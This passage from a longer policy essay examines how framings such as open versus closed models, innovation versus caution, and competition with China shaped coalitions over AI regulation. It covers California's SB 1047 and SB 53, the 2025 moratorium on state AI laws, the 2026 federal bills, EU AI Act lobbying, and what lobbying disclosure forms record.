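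Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed California's SB 1047. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, and OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Google and OpenAI sold mainly closed models, so the bill's threat to open developers can't have been their main reason.

The AI Alliance centered its case against the bill on openness. IBM and Meta launched the group in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. In its statement supporting a veto, the Alliance says the bill would burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and increase "reliance on proprietary systems". It adds that the concerns it raised in May remained, but doesn't mention the amendments or explain why they fell short. The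 statement doesn't list the members who agreed with it, so readers can't tell whether a given member university shared Meta's view.

Others with less obvious commercial motives objected too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped to start the modern era of AI research, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development". She argued that nobody would build on a model that its maker might have to switch off, and that the damage would be worst for university researchers, who rarely have models of their own. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research nonprofit EleutherAI sent Wiener a joint letter in August, and Mozilla later warned that the bill could concentrate power in a few companies. People in the open-source world have long held these positions, and nobody had to pay them to do so.

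Li's case shows how hard it can be to separate independent opinions from ones shaped by financial interest. At the time, she was building World Labs, a startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. That is a reason to read her argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. She had long asked for more computing power for public research, so she would probably have disliked the bill anyway.

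Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Her objection used the ethics-versus-safety framing. Wiener answered that other bills before the California legislature dealt with many of those harms. Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

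### The veto

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, so the objection about openness did not take away the bill's majority, unlike the framing in the invented chamber of 100. The bill died when Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom did not mention open models in his veto message. His main complaint was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He wrote that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before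 acting.

This reasoning conflicts with the open-source groups' case. They wanted the state to leave small developers alone, but a governor who took his own argument seriously would have extended the rules to small models, many of them open. Either the campaign over openness didn't persuade Newsom or he preferred not to say that it had. A veto message is a public justification and may not give all his reasons, and he had heard from Pelosi, investors and most of the state's largest AI companies before he wrote it.

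### SB 53 and what had changed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, and Li was one of its three leaders. The group's report appeared in June 2025. Wiener drew on it for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first.

SB 53 kept the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training cost with a revenue test. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise alarms. The law has no shutdown requirement, annual audit or general duty of reasonable care to prevent harm. The maximum civil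 penalty is $1 million per violation.

Open developers can meet nearly all of these obligations without controlling other people's copies of their models. Meta, for example, can publish a plan and a report about a model and then release the model. This removed the strongest argument that openness and regulation were in conflict, but it meant dropping the provisions that would have done the most to prevent harm.

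Positions on the legislation changed along with its text. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta and OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, spoke well of the new law after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz gave it some credit for taking account of startups but still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. That objection, in the last row of the table above, is the only one that no amendment for open developers could have resolved.

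SB 53 dropped so much at once that nobody can say whether the concessions on openness turned a defeat into a law. It also dropped the audits and the liability, which companies with closed models had disliked as much as open developers had disliked the shutdown rule. In addition, Newsom was now being asked to approve the recommendations of his own experts.

### 2026: the frame turns round

In its 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", and gave this as a reason not to burden American developers. Two years later Chinese companies had largely caught up in open models, and some politicians cited this as a reason for restrictions.

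The argument began on July 16, 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, with open weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by unauthorized distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of a stronger model from Anthropic. Officials began to consider cutting off American access to Chinese models.

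Startups were the first to organize against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 of them wrote to the administration asking for targeted safeguards instead. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 24 a group of 25 companies and organizations published the industry letter on open weights, whose first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by August 2. By then Google and OpenAI had also asked the government to leave open models alone, although both earn their money mainly from closed ones. They gave up little by signing, since the letter commits its signers to nothing.

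Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's products from copying.

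Prior's report that Anthropic and OpenAI had been lobbying for tighter restrictions on open releases need not contradict Amodei, because a testing rule can be a tight restriction without being a ban. Suppose a model fails a test for help with biological weapons. A closed developer can add filters and monitoring on its own servers and try again, but an open developer needs safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, and removal currently costs a few thousand dollars. So once models became dangerous enough to fail, the same test would restrict open developers much more than closed ones. Amodei thinks there may be promising technical ways around this. The industry letter accepts "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and rejects "premature restrictions", but doesn't address what should happen to an open model that fails.

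On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think a model will be harder to remove, because anyone can copy it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

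They had evidence that the models were widely used. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an outside developer noticed. Bot Mutiny reports that in one year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models.

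The evidence of dependence is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and that the committees said this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

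The chairmen also warn about misuse, citing a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But as Amodei's argument would predict, their proposed restrictions would not have prevented the break-ins. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), but those rules would not apply to a foreign hacker.

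The report also recommends a national effort to build American open-weight models, so it is not a clear victory for the closed side. The announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), raised the concern that companies would have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. These proposals divide open models by nationality.

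| Who | On open weights in general | On Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the industry letter, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google | Against restrictions | The letter doesn't name China; Nvidia's chief executive says American firms should be free to use them |
| The nearly 200 startups | Depend on them | Against a broad ban, for targeted safeguards |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for mandatory tests of capable models | Against a ban on business use, for limits on chips and distillation |
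| The two House chairmen | For an American program | For a bar in federal work and sensitive infrastructure |
| The Trump administration | Its AI adviser David Sacks supports them | Undecided in November |

Trump administration officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

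### The five questions

SB 1047 is a poor candidate for a wedge when judged by whether the groups it divided had agreed beforehand. Its sponsors agreed with one another, but there is no dated record of the open-source groups supporting similar duties before the argument over openness began. The closest is the AI Alliance's statement that it supports "thoughtful AI regulation", which doesn't mention a specific measure.

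Opponents framed California's SB 1047 as an attack on open development and on the startups that rely on it. That was partly true of the early drafts and much less true of the final one. No prominent supporter is known to have withdrawn because of this framing. The bill kept its majority in the legislature, and Governor Newsom, who vetoed it, had declined to take a position beforehand.

The companies that the bill would have regulated gained, whether or not they published their models. Google and OpenAI avoided audits and shutdown rules partly because other people campaigned to defend open source. Andreessen Horowitz, which told Wiener that it held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms, also gained.

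Some of those who gained from the open-versus-closed framing publicly sponsored it. Andreessen Horowitz argued under its own name, and Meta helped launch the AI Alliance, though that was two months before Wiener introduced the bill. Li, Mozilla and EleutherAI had their own reasons. The record is consistent with interested companies amplifying a real disagreement, but it doesn't show that they created it.

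The 2026 case is harder to fit to the questions because the people the China framing might divide mostly oppose regulation. It separates Republicans who want fewer AI rules from Republicans who want fewer Chinese products, and it has set Andreessen Horowitz against two Republican chairmen over the use of cheap Chinese models. The startups named Anthropic and OpenAI as the likely winners from a ban, but both companies have publicly opposed one.

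## Coalition history: innovation versus caution

The fear of China that divided Republicans over cheap Chinese models is also a standard argument against regulating American AI companies at all. It is part of the innovation-versus-caution framing, in which every rule reduces the country's growth or its lead. The people who use this framing mostly want less regulation, and they use it publicly. It can still draw members away from groups that favor rules, because some of its claims are true.

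The simplest version of the innovation argument is that rules slow down AI developers by making them hire lawyers instead of engineers. Another version adds that whatever slows American companies helps Chinese ones. A third accepts that AI should be regulated but objects to leaving it to the states, because fifty state laws are harder to follow than one federal law. The third is the best wedge because people who want strict rules can agree with it in good faith. They may then back preemption, a federal law that blocks state rules, without getting any federal rules in return.

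### How good the arguments are

The number of state AI laws supports the complaint about fifty sets of state rules. Nearly 100 were in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Laws with the same purpose can also differ in their details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign rules and notes that states and countries disagree on key definitions and on which systems to cover.

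Costs like these fall hardest on small firms because they vary little with a firm's size. In a hypothetical example, learning one state's rules on hiring software and documenting that a product follows them costs $20,000. A startup that sells in 20 states and spends $2 million a year would pay $400,000, a fifth of its budget. A company with $200 billion in revenue would pay the same amount, or 0.0002% of its revenue.

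Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% just after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. People who want to limit the power of large technology companies have good reason to worry about that concentration.

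The argument has less force against rules on frontier models, because legislators can spare small firms the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53. It also seems odd that the largest companies pressed the case hardest, since they can easily afford lawyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), blocking state laws was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. The cost of following fifty laws is also a much stronger reason to replace them with one law than to replace them with nothing.

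The China argument depends on more assumptions. American rules have to slow American labs noticeably, Chinese labs have to face lighter rules, and the American rules have to apply to the models that decide who leads. Chinese labs do face rules, including a requirement since 2023 that companies register their public generative AI services. Most state laws, such as a Tennessee law against cloning a singer's voice, have no bearing on which country trains the strongest model. The argument is stronger against a rule that could hold back a leading model for months, though few states have proposed one.

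### The ten-year moratorium

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman told him at the hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That month, the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill.

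Republicans put the ban in the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Everything in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so Cruz wrote the ban as a condition on grants. He first proposed to shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, then narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said states could still lose all their broadband money.

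This first offer was aimed at senators from rural states, but it didn't satisfy them. Some Republicans still thought the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk, Axios reported, and some thought their own states had good AI laws. One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to stop people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. She had also spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harm.

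On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that seemed designed for her. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

That condition may have undone the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025) analyzed the text for the Institute for Law & AI on the evening it appeared, in *The AI Moratorium*. They reasoned that a court could easily find the ELVIS Act's burden disproportionate, because the act almost exclusively targets AI systems and AI companies bear nearly all of its cost. They concluded that the amendment would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn had in mind. Laws written to address AI usually burden AI more than other things, so the exemption was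 safest for general laws that had little to do with AI.

There is little sign that the exemptions detached child-safety groups and artists, if that was their purpose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects reactions from the day after the announcement. Songwriters of North America said that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that the senators had written the text without its input and that it strongly opposed the result. More than 130 organizations made the same legal point as Arnold and Bullock. Cantwell's office compiled the reactions to defeat the compromise, so the collection leaves out anyone who liked the deal, but it includes the groups that the exemptions were supposed to please.

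Blackburn's split from the moratorium's opponents lasted less than a day. On Monday night she said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported. She then joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz voted to strike his own proposal.

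### Why the frame failed in July 2025

The margin makes the moratorium look more hopeless than it was. Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, noted that just hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the arithmetic makes his claim plausible. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members who voted with the Democrats. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the beginning. Those four and the 47 made 51 votes, just enough to strike it. Without Blackburn they had 50, and a tied vote defeats an amendment. Once she left the deal, Cruz was going to lose, and the other senators had no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision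 that would fail.

The moratorium failed by a small number of votes, and a better drafted exemption might have saved it. But it was fragile because the argument for one federal law over fifty state laws only works if there is a federal law. Steyer complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Blackburn similarly said on the Senate floor that the states had passed laws on privacy and deepfakes after Congress had failed to. Before preempting the states, she said, Congress had to pass something like the Kids Online Safety Act.

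The moratorium's opponents also had existing laws to lose. People who want a future AI law may disagree about what should be in it, as the invented chamber of 100 did. But unions could defend existing limits on automation, and civil rights groups could defend existing bans on discriminatory hiring software, without agreeing on which risks matter most. The moratorium threatened all of these laws at once. A committee of state legislators from both parties said afterward that it had "further united us".

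Some opponents also argued that the vague standard would leave companies facing a different patchwork. Andrews reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expected it to invite lawsuits over which laws survived, with courts deciding state by state.

### A frame that divided its own side

The innovation frame split Republicans, though it was supposed to set them against cautious Democrats. The people Gage calls the Tech Right, including the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, pushed for the ban. Two other Republican groups opposed it for different reasons.

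Republican governors were defending their own powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of them in a letter against the moratorium and afterward called the vote a "monumental win" for Republican governors. The populists distrusted the companies. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis said that tech lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the compromise. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House version and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. She threatened to vote against the final bill if the Senate kept the ban. Her threat mattered because the House passed that bill by only 218 to 214.

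Neither group had to be cautious about AI to vote this way. The case fits Schattschneider's account of how one conflict displaces another, but here the displacement worked against industry. The question changed from whether America should move fast to whether Washington and large technology companies should overrule the states.

In explaining the defeat, Cruz tried to make the dispute once again one between Republicans and their usual adversaries. He blamed "outside interests" and listed opponents who "hated the moratorium", including China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it.

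### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders circulated new language to preempt state AI laws and looked for another bill that Congress had to pass (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They planned to attach it to the annual defense bill but dropped it in early December after many of the same groups objected. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

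Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of the problem. It also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law for Congress that would override state AI rules but not child-safety laws. That exemption was evidently meant to avoid a repeat of July's opposition from child-safety groups.

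The threat doesn't seem to have deterred many states. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had just passed a bill on frontier models. An executive order could not stop state regulation, and the industry still needed Congress.

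### The federal bills of 2026

In 2026, supporters of preemption stopped relying on exemptions from a ban and began offering federal rules in exchange for a ban. Each proposal offered something to a different part of the pro-regulation coalition.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March | Would override some of them | Child safety and copyright | Blackburn went on to negotiate with the White House |
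| White House trade, June | Would block them for three years | Kids Online Safety Act, protection against digital copies of artists, age checks | No agreement; a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act separately in August |
| Great American AI Act, June | Would block rules on model development for three years | Measures against catastrophic risks | Its sponsors revised it into the FRONTIER Act |
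| FRONTIER Act, June | Would block fewer of them | Stronger auditing | Had not become law by late November |
| Senate draft, September | Would override them | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled before the election |

Blackburn's position changed the most. Nine months after she helped kill the moratorium, she published a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override some state laws. The White House released its own framework the same week, combining broad preemption with a "light-touch" approach to regulation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). By June she and the White House were working on the trade in the table. This was consistent with what she had said in 2025, since the Kids Online Safety Act had been her condition all along.

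The child-safety groups were harder to win over. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that they were uncomfortable with blocking state laws, and that factions in the White House disagreed over how many laws to block. Elizabeth Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) found that some advocates would not endorse the package until they saw its text. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, wanted it to preempt state laws only as far as the new federal protections reached, because otherwise "you're going to preempt far more than what you protect."

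Cochrane's rule is a useful test for such trades, and the White House's opening position seems to have failed it. According to Mitchell's sources, officials briefing the advocates discussed blocking a broad set of state laws for children, including age checks on social media and rules on chatbots. The White House said it had no position on those ideas. Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, partly because of the preemption, and one advocate took this as a sign that the bill had become too weak. This reasoning follows the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, with the advocate in the Baptist role. It is reasonable as a warning, but Meta also had another motive, since the package included an app store bill that could have shifted some of its liability to Google and Apple.

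The trade also put members of the 2025 coalition on opposite sides. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, had opposed the moratorium alongside the child-safety groups. Both oppose the Kids Online Safety Act because they think it would push websites to check everyone's age and collect more personal data. When the Senate Commerce Committee advanced that bill in August, the children's group Fairplay called its Senate version the most protective of the children's bills, while an ACLU lawyer warned of "invasive identity verification measures", as Common Dreams reported. The two sides have disagreed about this for years, but offering a bill that half of a coalition wants and the other half fears is still likely to divide it, whether or not the White House intended that.

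The trade failed for a different reason. The House passed its own package in June without the duty of care that the Senate sponsors considered essential, and Blackburn and her co-author, Richard Blumenthal, called the package "dead on arrival".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked California's law on disclosing training data. Industry, labor and civil society groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill also divided House Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group willing to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted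 sweeping regulation.

Some objectors were open to a revised bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed passing the draft but called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI. It said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Trahan and Obernolte then produced the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stronger auditing. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had been concerned about the first draft. In a statement quoted by Capitol Releases, she called the revision the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted improvements.

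Purser changed position because the text changed, as Anthropic did on California's SB 1047. A group that gives up some state laws for federal rules it prefers is making a bargain, so this was not a successful wedge. The framing damages the coalition when a group gives up state laws and gets little in return, and nobody has persuaded a large part of the coalition to do that.

The September draft offered the most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could stop the release of some unsafe models, and companies could appeal in federal court. This is much stricter than SB 53, and the China argument is strongest against this kind of rule. Cruz had proposed the moratorium in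 the name of competing with China, yet he was now prepared to discuss letting the government block American models. From June 2025 to September 2026, nearly all the Republican offers shared only one feature, which was that they would override state laws. That suggests preemption mattered more to its sponsors than light regulation did, although growing alarm about AI in 2026 may also have changed Cruz's mind.

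The talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz saying that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had been pressing for a vote on their own bill.

Then the Democrats won the Senate. On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race to lead the new majority. He asked for outside evaluation of AI models, measures against cyber and biological risks, clear rules for companies, and support for open-source innovation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the next leader to consider a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. The list has something for nearly every part of the pro-regulation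 coalition, and it doesn't mention state laws. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, which is at least four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, so Republicans may well ask for preemption again in return for their votes.

### Europe: one law, then a delay

Opponents of the EU's AI Act couldn't complain about a patchwork of laws, because the Act was a single law for 27 countries. They had to rely on arguments about growth and competition with foreign companies, and they made more progress than their American counterparts.

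In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, to its version of the Act. By October, negotiators for Parliament and the national governments were converging on a tiered approach, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed this approach in a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument against SB 1047 the next year.

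Mistral, a Paris startup only a few months old, was the French government's best hope for a European competitor to OpenAI. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and lobbied against strict rules for models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead. In Germany, the startup Aleph Alpha made a similar case. The governments had reason to listen because they wanted European AI companies and had few candidates.

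They won only part of what they wanted, because the deal of December 8, 2023, kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them and respect copyright law, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those that used more than 10^25 operations in training, also have to test for serious risks and report incidents. Few models at the time met that threshold.

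In February 2024, weeks after the governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to American companies. They suspected that Microsoft had benefited from Mistral's lobbying. Microsoft probably had, since looser rules for models would have helped every developer, but nobody has shown that it sponsored the lobbying.

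The argument returned once companies had to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The European Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify Europe's digital rules. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for AI built into products such as medical devices as late as August 2028. One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More than 120 civil society groups objected to the package. The delay required the consent of Parliament and the national governments.

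The proposed delay affected the coalition that had supported the Act unevenly. It postponed the protections against discrimination and unfair decisions that the ethics camp cared about most. The rules for the most powerful models, which mattered more to the safety camp, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in place. The delay could divide the two camps even if nobody planned it to, because the safety camp had less to lose.

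### The five questions

Before the July 2025 vote, the moratorium's opponents wrote letters asking the Senate to remove the ban. The letters give a dated record of agreement on a specific position, which is missing from both earlier disputes. The wedge framing set innovation against a patchwork of state laws. Only Blackburn is known to have withdrawn her opposition, and she returned to it within a day. The states and everyone who relied on their laws gained.

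The frame had more success with the 2026 bills, but they are harder to classify. Blackburn and some Democrats came to accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. The companies would have gained a single set of rules and the coalition would have gained federal protections. Which side gained more would have depended on the text, and none of the bills passed.

Europe in 2023 is the clearest wedge of the three. Negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered approach when three governments withdrew their support, in a debate framed around Europe's place in the AI race. Mistral had openly campaigned for lighter rules than Parliament wanted, and it got them. But the governments already wanted national champions before Mistral lobbied them, so the company seems to have exploited an existing disagreement.

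Of the five questions, who sponsored the frame is therefore the easiest to answer here. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI argued under their own names for fewer state rules, and Mistral did the same for lighter European rules. Companies and investors also funded super PACs that campaigned on AI in the 2026 midterms.

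## Lobbying and campaign filings: who paid, and what the records leave out

Microsoft, Meta and Mistral argued under their own names. Researchers tracing sponsors who would rather stay hidden usually start with the reports that lobbyists and political committees must file. These reports are good evidence of who spent money and on what subject, but hardly any of the forms have a space for the arguments used, such as wedge framings.

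### What each record contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the US federal government to report every three months, but it defines lobbyists and lobbying narrowly. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for that client, so a chief executive can spend a day with senators without being listed. Testimony to Congress doesn't count as lobbying, so the Act didn't cover one of the best-known uses of the innovation framing, when Sam Altman told senators how hard it would be to comply with fifty sets of state rules. The Act's definitions also exclude grants to think tanks and advertising aimed at the public.

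California requires similar quarterly reports, with bills and payments, from anyone who employs a lobbyist. The bill analyses published by its legislature are more useful for studying coalitions. Committee staff list the organizations for and against each bill, based on the letters they sent, and usually summarize the arguments. For a bill like SB 1047, the lists show who had taken a side by a given date. But a group that objected to an early draft may stay on the list after an amendment has met its objection, and the list doesn't show who funds the group.

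Lobbyists in Brussels estimate their yearly costs in the EU's transparency register, and commissioners, their senior staff and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that two-thirds of Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, as Transformer reported. The meeting logs give a name, a date and a subject. Some members complained that companies had approached them through "shell organisations", and in those cases the log would show only the shell. The EU's records also cover only its own institutions, and much of the lobbying that mattered before France, Germany and Italy turned against the tiered rules for models in November 2023 had probably gone to ministries in Paris and Berlin.

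Committees that spend money on U.S. federal elections report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super PACs must name their donors and, for each ad, name a candidate and state whether they support or oppose that person.

| Record | Sum | Bill | Position | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying report | Yes | Often | No | No |
| California lobbying report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
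| California bill analysis | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, in summary |
| EU transparency register | Yearly estimate | Sometimes | No | No |
| EU meeting log | No | Subject only | No | No |
| FEC filing | Yes | No | On a candidate | No |

### A federal lobbying report, line by line

Anthropic files some of the more detailed federal reports. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is dated July 20 and signed by Anthony Cimino, one of its lobbyists.

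| Line | What the filer must enter | What Anthropic entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Name, address, client, identity numbers | Its San Francisco address and two registration numbers |
| 8–11 | Period and type of report | The second quarter of 2026 |
| 12–13 | Income, for a lobbying firm, or expenses, for an organization with its own lobbyists | Expenses of $1.97 million |
| 14 | Accounting method | The federal definitions, if it kept the previous quarter's method |
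| 15 | General issue codes | Seven: computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor |
| 16 | Specific issues | 25 entries under the computer code, including 12 numbered bills |
| 17 | Chambers and agencies contacted | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury |
| 18 | Names of lobbyists | Seven |
| 19 | Interests of foreign entities | Nothing |
| 20–28 | Changes to the registration | Nothing |
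| 29 | Lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud and similar crimes | Nobody |

Quartz (2026) reports the sum on line 13 of Anthropic's lobbying filing. It covers all 25 entries, so nobody can work out what Anthropic spent on any one of them. A typical entry on line 16 reads "S.3062 - GUARD Act; provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The GUARD Act would keep minors away from AI companions. The entry would be the same whether Anthropic was fighting the bill, supporting it or asking for one changed word.

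Meta lobbied on children's online safety bills in early 2026 and reportedly dropped its opposition to one package that summer, but the lobbying form does not require companies to disclose such a change.

Anthropic's report lists neither of June's preemption bills, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, although preemption was the most contested question of the quarter. Its entry for "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover both. The "U.S. Senate" entry on line 17 is just as broad, since it could mean Ted Cruz or Richard Blumenthal.

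The column for lobbyists' former government jobs is blank in the July report because filers give them only when a lobbyist is new. Anthropic (2026) listed them in its report for January to March. One lobbyist had handled Senate relations in the Biden White House, and another had been deputy chief of staff to two members of Congress.

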